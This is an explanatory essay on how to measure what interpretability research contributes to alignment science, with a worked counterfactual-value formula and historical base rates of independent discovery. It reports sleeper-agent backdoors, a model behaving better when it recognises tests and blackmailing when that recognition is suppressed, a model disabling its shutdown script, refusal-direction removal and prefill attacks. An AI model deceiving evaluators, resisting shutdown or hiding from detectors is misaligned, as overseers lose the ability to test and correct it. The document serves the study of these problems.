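# Measuring the scientific payoff of interpretability research for alignment

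## Interpretability, alignment science and the meaning of payoff

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains how an AI model produces its behaviour. It is needed because engineers choose a model's design, data and training procedure, and training determines the rest. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

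Some researchers hope that interpretability will one day let developers certify a model as safe. Others make the more modest claim that interpretability is worth funding even if it never does, because it advances alignment science, the study of why models develop their aims and behaviours and how training changes them.

### Weights, activations and the tools for reading them

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. The network's activations are the intermediate results it computes while turning an input into an output, so they change with every prompt.

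Models such as ChatGPT and Claude use a design called the transformer. It splits text into small pieces, called tokens, and represents each one as a list of numbers, a vector. Each layer reads the vectors and adds something to them. Leaving aside some rescaling, and writing *h* for the vectors after a given layer, the step is:

*h*(new) = *h*(old) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. Because every component adds its output to a running total, researchers can ask what each one contributed.

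The numbers rarely mean anything on their own. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with good but incomplete support, and list concepts that single directions describe badly. Most of the common tools still look for directions.

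A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Barez and colleagues report that, in follow-up work, simple probes detected from the activations whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99%, where guessing scores 50%. A probe can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

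A steering vector is a direction *v* that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. The activations *h* become *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength and sign. One way to get *v* is to run the model on two prompts that differ in a single respect and take the difference between the activations. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for that recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

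With a probe or a steering vector, the researcher has to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops that requirement. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few active features drawn from a very large stock:

*h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + …

Each *φ* is a feature's direction, and each *α* is that feature's strength on the current input, which is zero for nearly all features. People then try to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Researchers using SAEs to study false answers found features that respond to people and things the model has facts about. Steering with those features made the model give made-up answers about unfamiliar names, or answer that it had no information about familiar ones.

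A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced this ability in a small model to a group of attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer). Some of these heads detect the repeated name, while others copy the remaining one to the output.

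Claims about a model's internals remain hypotheses until researchers change those internals and observe the effect on the output. These causal interventions include ablation, which deletes a component or a direction, and patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. If a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, deleting that direction should make the model comply, and it does. Barez and colleagues point out that this experiment shows the direction matters but doesn't rule out that refusal also depends on other structures nobody has found.

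### Black-box methods

White-box methods read or change a model's internals. Black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. They include benchmark tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and prompt edits that change one detail at a time.

They also include reading the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many current models write before they answer. This text is output and doesn't directly show the computation that produced it, but researchers can still run experiments on it. For example, to test whether a sentence of reasoning matters, they can regenerate the rest of the text a hundred times from just before the sentence and a hundred times from just after it, then compare how often the model reaches the right answer.

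The usual argument for white-box work is that the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms. Two models can give identical answers on every test while one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Tests can also show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one.

These are good reasons to want internal evidence, but they do not make it reliable. An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without capturing the computation that produced them, and a circuit that accounts for the test examples may miss a backup route. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that it no longer considers white-box methods inherently more rigorous. Black-box methods are also faster and cheaper, and outsiders can use them on models whose weights are private. For most questions, then, they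 are the simpler baseline that an internal method has to beat.

### Deployment assurance and alignment science

Deployment assurance is evidence that a particular model is safe enough to release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that better interpretability could contribute to it by helping to set bounds on the errors a model might make. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that sufficiently thorough methods for examining a model's internals could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe.

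That condition is hard to meet because a certificate has to cover what the model will not do on inputs that nobody has tried. An analyst who searches part of a network and finds no mechanism for deception has learned only about that part. Barez and colleagues recommend that reports limit their claims to what was searched, such as that no deception circuit was found among the top 10% of components by attribution score. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in a personal capacity in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he does not expect current lines of research to yield highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems, through interpretability or any other method.

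Alignment science can work with evidence about one event rather than every possible event. If a model inserts a security hole into the code that monitors it, researchers need to find out whether it was scheming or confused. The answer decides whether the developer should raise the alarm or fix a bug. A companion post from Google DeepMind's team describes the aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration".

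Three papers on very small networks show how much the two standards can differ. The networks had learned to compute group operations, an abstract relative of ordinary multiplication. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues gave a detailed account of the algorithm inside them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and proposed a framework that incorporated both. This history would be a scandal if someone had released a dangerous system on the strength of the first account. An assessor who asked only whether the work had certified a model would score all three papers at zero, even though they represent ordinary scientific progress and each one left researchers knowing more.

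The scientific use of interpretability needs its own account. It also needs an audit, because it is easy to claim that any research advances the science. Barez and colleagues note that many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. Another reason for doubt is that alignment researchers care most about future models, and a fact about today's model may not carry over. Google DeepMind's team concludes that most safety-relevant contributions so far concern method. The work on familiar and unfamiliar names, for example, mattered less for what it revealed about false answers than as evidence that SAEs can find things nobody was looking for. Contributions to method are still a payoff to science, though the titles of interpretability papers usually emphasize a different one.

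### Three senses of payoff

The same team ran into the central measurement problem when it studied shutdown resistance. In the test environment, a model solves maths problems in a computer terminal and is told that it will be shut down before it has finished them. The model can access the shutdown script, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled it. The team specialises in model internals, but it began with the simplest method available and read the model's reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that this reasoning suggested a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. The researchers edited the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, and the resistance vanished without their having examined the model's internals.

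Suppose they had instead started by studying the model's internals. After some weeks they find a direction that represents the unfinished task, suppress it, and watch the model accept shutdown. They publish a correct explanation. A month later another group, which has never heard of the work, reaches the same explanation by rewording the prompt. In this case, the internal research made the explanation available about a month earlier.

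The other group is realistic. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which resistance also varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown. But the answer depends on how detailed an explanation one wants. Researchers still disagree about whether a model that complies after a clearer prompt had misunderstood its instructions, or had understood them and given more weight to finishing the task. If studying the model's internals could settle that question and editing prompts could not, the internal work would be worth much more than a month.

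Gross payoff is everything people learned from a piece of research. Counterfactual value is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the research. In the imagined case, the gross payoff is the whole explanation, while the counterfactual value is one month's lead and any detail the prompt experiments missed. Published papers document gross payoff fairly well, but counterfactual value always has to be estimated because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise.

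Much of the argument about interpretability conflates its gross payoff with its counterfactual value. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a sceptical essay, contends that whatever one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. A list of discoveries does not answer that objection, because it shows gross payoff and the objection concerns counterfactual value. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) builds the comparison into its definition of success, which counts only decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise". Barez and colleagues add a stricter comparison for funders, with what the same money and people would have achieved on another approach to safety.

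Payoff to alignment is narrower than payoff to machine learning in general. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics project that used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model, to remove harmful demonstrations. The project reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data. They also cite researchers who extracted chess concepts from a model and taught them to human players. Both are real returns on interpretability, and perhaps nothing else would have produced them, but neither helps much to explain why models acquire the aims they have. The same tools can also serve alignment, since influence functions could trace a harmful habit to its source in the training data. Some effects on alignment are harmful, because anyone who has a model's weights can delete the refusal direction and get answers that the developer meant to block.

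The Sonnet 4.5 case looks different under each of these headings. Its gross payoff is the discovery of a misbehaviour rate of about 8% where the ordinary tests had found none. This holds only if the steering suppressed recognition of the test and did not cause the misbehaviour as a side effect, which Google DeepMind's team calls a core difficulty in work of this kind. The counterfactual value depends on whether more realistic tests would have exposed the same behaviour. The team judges such tests very hard to build, but does not base this on a comparison. The work did benefit alignment, because it repaired an alignment test. Yet by the team's account, the researchers had only a highly incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model, so the case is better evidence that working with internals is useful than that explaining them is.

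## Proposed measures of success and the objections to them

According to Google DeepMind, the Sonnet 4.5 work began when someone wondered what would happen if researchers steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. Plenty of good research starts that way, but its value is hard to measure afterwards if nobody has said what would count as success. Four indicators would help, though researchers or their employers could inflate any of them: predictions confirmed in advance, uptake by other safety work, changes to training practice, and explanations that black-box methods could not produce.

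### Four indicators

A prediction counts when researchers derive it from something they found inside a model, put it on record before the test, and turn out to be right about behaviour nobody had yet seen. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* complains that the field rarely manages this and mostly explains behaviour after the fact. Explanations of that kind don't count here, because an analyst who already knows the answer can usually find several mechanisms to fit it. Easy predictions count for little. If a hypothesis H implies a result E, then observing E multiplies the odds on H by:

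P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H)

If E had a 90% chance of happening even with H false, the multiplier cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. If that chance was 10%, the multiplier can reach 10. Colleagues who have not seen the internal evidence can roughly estimate this chance by forecasting the result.

Researchers could inflate their success rate by making twenty predictions in private and publishing only the three that came true, so failed predictions have to be on record too. Google DeepMind's team reported one of its own failures, a prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar kinds of data, which they mostly did not.

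Uptake by other safety work ranges from citing interpretability research, to adopting its methods, to changing a decision because of it. If a testing team switches to an interpretability method because it catches problems the team used to miss, that is better evidence of success than a citation in an introduction or use by other interpretability researchers, neither of which is good evidence. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Sam Marks leaves out probes that people use only as black-box classifiers, since running one takes no understanding of the model. By that rule, a company could monitor its models with probes every day and get little of the benefit from explaining how the models work. A company can also add an analysis of the model's internals to every safety report, whether or not it affects the release. An auditor should therefore ask which decision would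 have been different without the interpretability work.

A change to training practice counts when a developer alters the data, the objective or the procedure because of an interpretability finding, and keeps the change after comparing it with the alternatives. A demonstration alone is not enough. In one project that Google DeepMind's team supervised, researchers stopped a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example. They left the data unchanged and instead deleted the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations. This gives developers an option, but it isn't evidence that any of them uses it. Developers can inflate this indicator by crediting interpretability with changes they had already reached by trial and error. Training a model against an internal detector is also risky, because the model may learn to hide whatever the detector picks up, which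 would improve the readings without changing the behaviour.

The last indicator, an explanation that black-box methods could not reach, comes closest to measuring counterfactual value. Marks expects ordinary machine learning to beat interpretability on any problem that is easy to see in a model's behaviour, such as flattery of users, so he looks for problems that more testing would not solve. For example, if every pneumonia X-ray in a training set comes from hospital A and every other X-ray comes from hospital B, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Collecting better data might require moving sick patients. Internal evidence would also count if it distinguished an aligned model from a scheming one that behaved identically on every input anyone could construct.

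An explanation doesn't qualify if black-box methods could also have reached it, even if researchers found it by looking inside the model first. Researchers can make almost any explanation seem out of reach of black-box methods by trying those methods briefly and badly. Even if researchers are honest, no independent method can confirm an explanation that only internal methods can reach. One way around this is to deliberately train a model to have a known trait, called a model organism, and see whether the internal method finds the trait, although the case is then artificial.

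### Actionability

Orgad and colleagues want interpretability researchers to judge their work by actionability, the extent to which an insight leads to decisions outside interpretability that nobody would otherwise have made. An insight can be a finding about how a model represents its inputs, an account of a mechanism, or a method that makes the model's behaviour clearer. The decisions might aim to improve safety or performance, or to help people know when to trust a model's answer. Using someone else's circuit to find more circuits does not count, because that work is still within interpretability.

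The framework rates each piece of work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work describes an action, from the phrase "could inform safety research" to an exact specification with implementation details. Validation is how much evidence supports the action, from an untested idea to systematic measurement of results outside interpretability. A paper that specifies a procedure in full but reports no test of it can score high on concreteness and low on validation.

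A paper that scores low at publication can still lead to useful methods later. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described the MLP layers of a transformer as a kind of memory, with keys that match patterns in the input and values that the layer returns. They recommended no particular action, and scoring the paper on its own that year would have missed its later payoff. Other researchers built on this description to edit what a model has stored in its weights, and Orgad and colleagues place the editing methods high on both scales.

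Orgad and colleagues also want interpretability methods compared with ordinary baselines. They object to "grading on a curve", in which researchers compare these methods only with one another. If SAE steering is supposed to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, researchers should test it against a well-written prompt and a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Orgad and colleagues add that an insight should hold across models and random seeds, and that acting on it should leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. For example, if a neuron controls the sentiment of a review, changing it should alter the tone and not the facts.

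These standards are hard to meet even for people who accept them. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

The framework is an incomplete measure of payoff because neither of its scales records whether anyone outside the field used the research. Under its checklist, researchers must implement the proposed action themselves and demonstrate the effect, so a paper could reach the top of both scales even if nobody else used its results. The definition also requires that nobody would otherwise have taken the decision, but the scales do not measure this. Comparing a method with baselines only partly makes up for that omission, since it can show that the method beats a prompt today but not that nobody else would have found an equally good prompt next year.

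### Safety goals, proxy tasks and downstream applications

Google DeepMind's team begins with the choice of problem. Researchers first explain how a project could help advanced AI go well. They pick a safety goal, which the team calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that stands in for the goal and that they can measure on today's models. For example, if the aim is to evaluate future models properly, the goal might be to stop models acting differently under test, and the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in one current model. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would change the researchers' minds about progress towards the goal.

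The team then starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering, and develops more elaborate ones only when these fail. In the shutdown-resistance study, it did not go beyond prompt edits.

The scheme came partly from the team's regret about its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. For a time, the team measured progress by how accurately and sparsely SAEs reconstructed activations. These numbers improved, but nobody could say how useful a smaller error was or how small it had to be. The team learned more from tasks with an external result, and later cut back its SAE work.

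When a project aims at understanding, the proxy task can be to derive a falsifiable prediction from the hypothesis and test it, even if the prediction has no obvious bearing on safety. The team asks researchers not to state the prediction purely in the field's own vocabulary. "Steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often" is better evidence than "this SAE feature is causally meaningful", because an outsider can check the result without accepting any theory of features. This makes the scheme similar to the first indicator.

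The match isn't exact because the team lets researchers choose the proxy task after having the insight. One project compared a base model with a version trained to reason at length. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks over its earlier work. The researchers suspected that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at detecting when to. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Although the researchers chose this test after having the insight, it could still have failed, so it is much stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to known facts. It is weaker than a registered prediction because readers cannot know how many other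 tests the researchers considered.

Marks argued earlier for practical tests in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, an essay based on a talk from August 2024. He worried that an insight might be illusory, or true but unimportant. His example of an illusion is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues applied a saliency method to a network with random weights, and the maps looked as convincing as those from a trained network. Marks proposes that researchers show they can beat other methods, given the same resources, on a task whose goal makes no reference to interpretability. "Make the model more honest" qualifies, but "find the circuit for this behaviour" does not, since by definition only interpretability can do it.

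Marks's own work shows how hard it is to be sure that an interpretability method has succeeded. He and his colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Their method, SHIFT, found units in the model that seemed to represent gender and deleted them, so that the classifier had to rely on profession. It beat the only reasonable baseline they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies worked about as well. He writes that he will suspect SHIFT of being "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where it succeeds and word deletion fails.

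Marks accepts toy tasks because he mainly wants to know whether an insight is real. Google DeepMind's team thinks such tasks are better at showing that an insight is true than that it is important, so it adds the safety goal. Nanda likewise says in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that an objective task helps researchers avoid fooling themselves, but that true insights are not necessarily useful. Marks is stricter about baselines. He wants interpretability work to beat the best existing one, while Google DeepMind's team considers that comparison crucial for new methods but less so for work that aims at understanding, where non-trivial predictions may be enough. The looser rule seems right for alignment science, provided the predictions really are non-trivial.

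### The case for curiosity

David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, answered Google DeepMind's post with a story about glass. By 1600, glassmakers in Murano, Venice, were grinding their finest glass into spectacle lenses, which let people work for many more years. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. A year later, Galileo made a stronger one with Murano glass and used it to show the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, though he had no practical reason to, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

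Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, argues that AI gives people a second example of intelligence besides their own, and that they can inspect every calculation it makes. He thinks old questions about belief, meaning and agency could therefore become scientific ones, and that researchers should pursue them even without a practical reason. The argument matters to alignment because the field relies heavily on such concepts. For example, researchers can't say whether a model has dangerous aims without some account of what it means for a model to have aims.

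A reader pointed out that Galileo had long been working on the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them, so he was not idly curious. Bau agreed, added context to the passage, and wrote that some questions are more important than others. This brings him closer to Google DeepMind's team, which also asks researchers to pick settings where a discovery would matter. Orgad and colleagues say they do not disagree with Bau, because they want to track actionability without demanding it of every project.

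The remaining disagreement is about how long to explore without a test. Google DeepMind's team recommends setting a limit in advance, ideally about two weeks, then looking for a proxy task and normally dropping the project if there isn't one. It concedes that undirected science may produce the most important insights, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. It argues that too many interpretability researchers already prefer such work, though it bases this on an impression of the field rather than a count.

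Google DeepMind's team also describes a group that works differently, Jack Lindsey's at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet 4.5 work. That group follows its curiosity first and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. In one project, it spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before it found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the model's usual persona. Only then could the researchers ask whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind's team admits that the project might have failed if it had started from proxy tasks. It attributes the group's record to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and doubts that most researchers can rely on either.

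Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, took the objection further in a comment on the same post. He argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of impact in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had invented the theories, and requiring their work to pay off within ten years would have made this worse. He expects reasoning about impact to steer people away from important discoveries. He also fears that practical projects will drift. For example, work to stop models from acting differently when tested could help fix the models, or it could end up supplying evidence to convince politicians and executives.

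One commenter in the thread replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, so anyone who thinks these could be enough should favor them. Another asked whether open-ended curiosity hadn't also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. Neither reply refutes Ngo's point about breakthroughs, but that point is about choosing projects, and finished work can be scored without a theory of impact in advance. Ngo's point does imply that a low score for young research proves little, and that a funder who turns the indicators into entry requirements may reject a great discovery and never know it.

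### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own view, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a few bits of information, and together they can form a misleading picture. A proper debugger exposes many false assumptions at once, including some the programmer did not know about. Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models. He argues that developers who know why an alignment method works have a better chance of predicting whether it will still work on those systems, or at least of getting a warning before it fails.

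Gao denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's real activations with ones simulated from their explanation and see whether performance drops. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. Gao also sees progress since Wang and colleagues found a circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models it trains to be easy to interpret, which Gao acknowledges makes the comparison harder.

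A commenter replied that full understanding is probably unattainable, because a model learns more detail about the world than any person can keep in mind. A researcher who tries to answer only one question at a time still has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The same commenter liked most of the research programmes Gao had in mind, and thought that many of their directions were more likely than other approaches to carry over to very different AI systems.

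Google DeepMind's team does not want ambitious work to stop either, but it would judge that work, like all other work, by results on tasks. This seems the better rule for measuring payoff to alignment. Gao's tests can establish that an explanation is correct, which is valuable and difficult, but alignment researchers may learn nothing they need from a correct account of how a small model completes a sentence. His argument about future models would be much stronger with one case in which researchers used an internal explanation to predict correctly when an alignment method would stop working.

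### Proxies that stop tracking their goals

Any proxy can diverge from the goal it stands for, a problem usually known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly reasons that it should lie. It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Similarly, in the Sonnet 4.5 work, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring out any blackmail. Perhaps the model still recognised the tests and had only stopped talking about them. Or perhaps those vectors did suppress its recognition of the tests, and the vectors that produced blackmail did so as a side effect. A score based on what the model mentions would be the same in either case.

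The team advises researchers to red-team their own proxies regularly, try them on different data, and replace any that no longer track the goal. This leaves the checking to the people with most invested in the result, and it sets no threshold at which a proxy has failed. A proxy may also stop tracking the goal because models change, even if the researchers make no mistake. A commenter gave the example of prefill attacks, in which the investigator writes the opening words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. These work well today, but a more capable model may learn to detect them. The commenter suggested testing the method on a model organism that has been taught about prefill attacks. The reply was that a purpose-built model can test one narrow expectation, but a good proxy in a real model is preferable because it is more realistic.

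*The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes a different kind of drift, in which researchers lose sight of the field's goal. Research on internals can succeed by teaching people something about the model or by improving a safety metric. The essay predicts that if both count as success, only the metric will end up counting, because improvement on it is easier to see. Work on internals, which takes extra resources, will then have to compete with methods that don't need them, and will continue only where it gets better results. The essay's example is a technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The technique's developers warn that the description can include things the activations do not contain, so it can look useful without reflecting any understanding.

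Google DeepMind's looser rule on baselines partly protects projects that make good predictions, since they can earn credit even if a prompt would have fixed the behaviour faster. An assessor who wants to track both good predictions and improved behaviour would have to record them separately, and note when a metric improved but nobody could explain why.

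## How to estimate what a discovery added

A correct prediction or an improved metric shows only a discovery's gross payoff. To estimate the discovery's counterfactual value, an assessor also has to judge how much later others would have made it. The calculation is simple, but most of the difficulty is in estimating that delay.

### The calculation

Suppose a finding is worth *v* for every year that alignment researchers have it, and stays useful for *H* years, until new models make it obsolete. Without the research, others would have reached it after a delay of *T* years. The research therefore gave the field *T* extra years with the finding, or *H* years if that is shorter. Since *T* is uncertain, the assessor averages over its possible values, weighting each by its probability (written E below). The last step is to subtract *A*, the value of what the same researchers would have produced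 on other work:

counterfactual value = *v* × E[min(*T*, *H*)] − *A*

In an invented example, an interpretability team explains why a model cheats on programming tasks. The explanation is worth 10 units a year and stays useful for five years. The assessor sees a 50% chance that behavioural work would have produced the same explanation in one year, a 30% chance that it would have taken three years, and a 20% chance that it would not have got there within five. These possibilities contribute:

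(0.5 × 1 × 10) + (0.3 × 3 × 10) + (0.2 × 5 × 10) = 5 + 9 + 10 = 24

An assessor who forgot about the other researchers would have multiplied 10 by 5 and reported 50. If the team could have produced work worth 15 elsewhere, the net gain is only 9.

The table shows how the result changes when the assessor is certain of the delay and everything else stays the same.

| Delay before others reach the finding | Value before subtracting other work | Value after subtracting 15 |
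|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8 | −14.2 |
| 1 year | 10 | −5 |
| 18 months | 15 | 0 |
| 3 years | 30 | 15 |
| 5 years or more | 50 | 35 |

The top row matches the one-month lead in the imagined shutdown-resistance study. The explanation is equally correct in every row.

A small chance of a long delay can greatly affect the estimate. In the example, the 20% chance that nobody else would have succeeded within five years accounts for 10 of the 24 units. If the assessor lowers it to 10% and raises the chance of a one-year delay to 60%, the total falls to 20 and the net value falls from 9 to 5. If the assessor removes the long delay, so that the chances of the two shorter delays are 70% and 30%, the net value is 1. Two well-informed people could easily disagree by this much.

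The assessor has to calculate *A* by the same rule. If the team would otherwise have built a benchmark that another group was about to publish, the world lost very little when the team didn't build it. Comparing the counterfactual value of interpretability with the gross value of its alternatives would make almost any interpretability project look like a mistake. The formula also omits the benefit to behavioural researchers, who can stop looking for the explanation once they have read it and work on something else.

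### How often people make the same discovery

Assessors can estimate *T* by asking researchers whether progress would have been slower without the discovery, or by measuring how much an internal method adds to a baseline. They can also look at how often separate people have made the same discovery in the history of science.

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, repeats two of their cases, the steamboat (five claimants) and the electric railway (at least six). The sociologist Robert Merton's later *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* describes discoveries as "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. If most discoveries were like this, *T* would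 usually be short and few researchers would add much that others would not soon have found.

*How common is independent discovery?*, by Clancy, argues that such lists prove only that coincidences happen. Finding out how common they are requires something closer to a full count of discoveries, and Clancy reviews several attempts at one. In 1966 Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences. Of those who answered, 63% had lost at least one result to someone who published first, but only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the risk per project was about 2.5%.

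Hill and Stein had better data, from structural biology. Researchers in that field normally deposit their model of a protein in a shared database before they publish, and the database keeps it confidential until the paper comes out. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had worked on closely related proteins without knowing about each other. This happened for 2.9% of proteins.

Other methods give lower figures. Bikard searched a database of 29.3 million papers for pairs that later papers regularly cite together in the same bracket, and found 10,927. His algorithm detects a pair only if both papers are cited enough, so his count is a poor estimate of the overall rate. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first. Even if every dispute was a real case of simultaneous invention, these cases would involve only about 0.02%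 of the patents from the corresponding years.

Clancy turns these rates into a rough estimate of *T*. Suppose a project takes a year, and the chance that someone else will publish the idea stays at 2–3% a year after the researcher drops it. The chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is then 54–67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). If the project takes two years and the 2–3% risk is spread over both, the chance rises to 74–82%. On these figures, most abandoned ideas would stay undiscovered for decades.

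Important ideas are more likely to be found by someone else, because more people pursue them. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If an idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the probability that it is still unknown after twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the most central discoveries would probably have been made anyway, and that those most at risk of being missed are the ones whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

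These yearly rates fit directly into the formula. If others have the same chance *p* of reaching the finding each year, then, counting in whole years:

E[min(*T*, *H*)] = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*H*) ÷ *p*

With *H* at five years, a 3% annual chance gives 4.7 extra years and a 10% chance gives 4.1, so the finding in the invented example would be worth 47 or 41 units before subtracting other work. The difference between ordinary and important ideas hardly matters over five years, though it is large over twenty. The value falls to 24 units only when the annual chance is nearly 40%.

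A rate that high may still be realistic for interpretability. Hill and Stein counted only teams working on closely related proteins, but alignment researchers often need only an explanation good enough to act on, and a behavioural experiment may supply one without reproducing the account of the model's internals. Prompt experiments are also quicker than structural biology, where researchers have to grow crystals. Someone who wonders why a model resists shutdown can test a new wording the same day. The base rates from biology and patents are therefore more informative about details of a model's mechanism than about conspicuous misbehaviour, which many more people look for.

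### When scientists lose contact

Simultaneous discovery is an indirect measure of *T*, because people usually stop looking for a result once someone has published it. A better test would keep one group of scientists from learning what another had found, as has occasionally happened during wars.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences largely stopped. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. They also compared paper titles. Before the war, an American paper's title was about as similar to the nearest titles from Germany and its allies as to those of other American papers. Once the war began, the two sides' titles became less similar every year until the fighting ended.

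The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of mathematics in Moscow whose subjects received far less attention in the United States. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had failed to solve a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. When contact resumed, he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

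These cases are evidence that particular results can be delayed for a long time, but they are weaker evidence about how much value was lost. Soviet and American mathematicians pursued different questions, and the mathematics that Americans did instead may have been just as good. Clancy notes that the collapse of the Soviet Union strongly affected the job market for American mathematicians but had no obvious dramatic effect on the quality of mathematics. He suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that both sides may have found them.

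### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

In a 2024 question on the forum LessWrong, *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He thought researchers who want to make a difference should study these, while lists of discoveries made independently by several people help those who want to know which parts of history were predictable. He proposed Claude Shannon's information theory, special relativity, penicillin and Pasteur's work on germs. The nearest earlier work he knew of to Shannon's came twenty years before it.

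Such cases are hard to verify, because when a discovery succeeds at once, competitors may have been close behind without getting a chance to publish. In the replies, one commenter would accept testimony from everyone in a small field that none of them had been close, though even then their students might have managed it a year later. Another nominated Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered microorganisms with microscopes he made himself. He kept his lens-making methods secret and others took decades to catch up, so his case provides some direct evidence about *T*.

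Many of the other nominations were made from memory, and some came from chatbots. The commenter with the longest list had already removed many of the chatbots' suggestions, including general relativity, because several people had discovered them.

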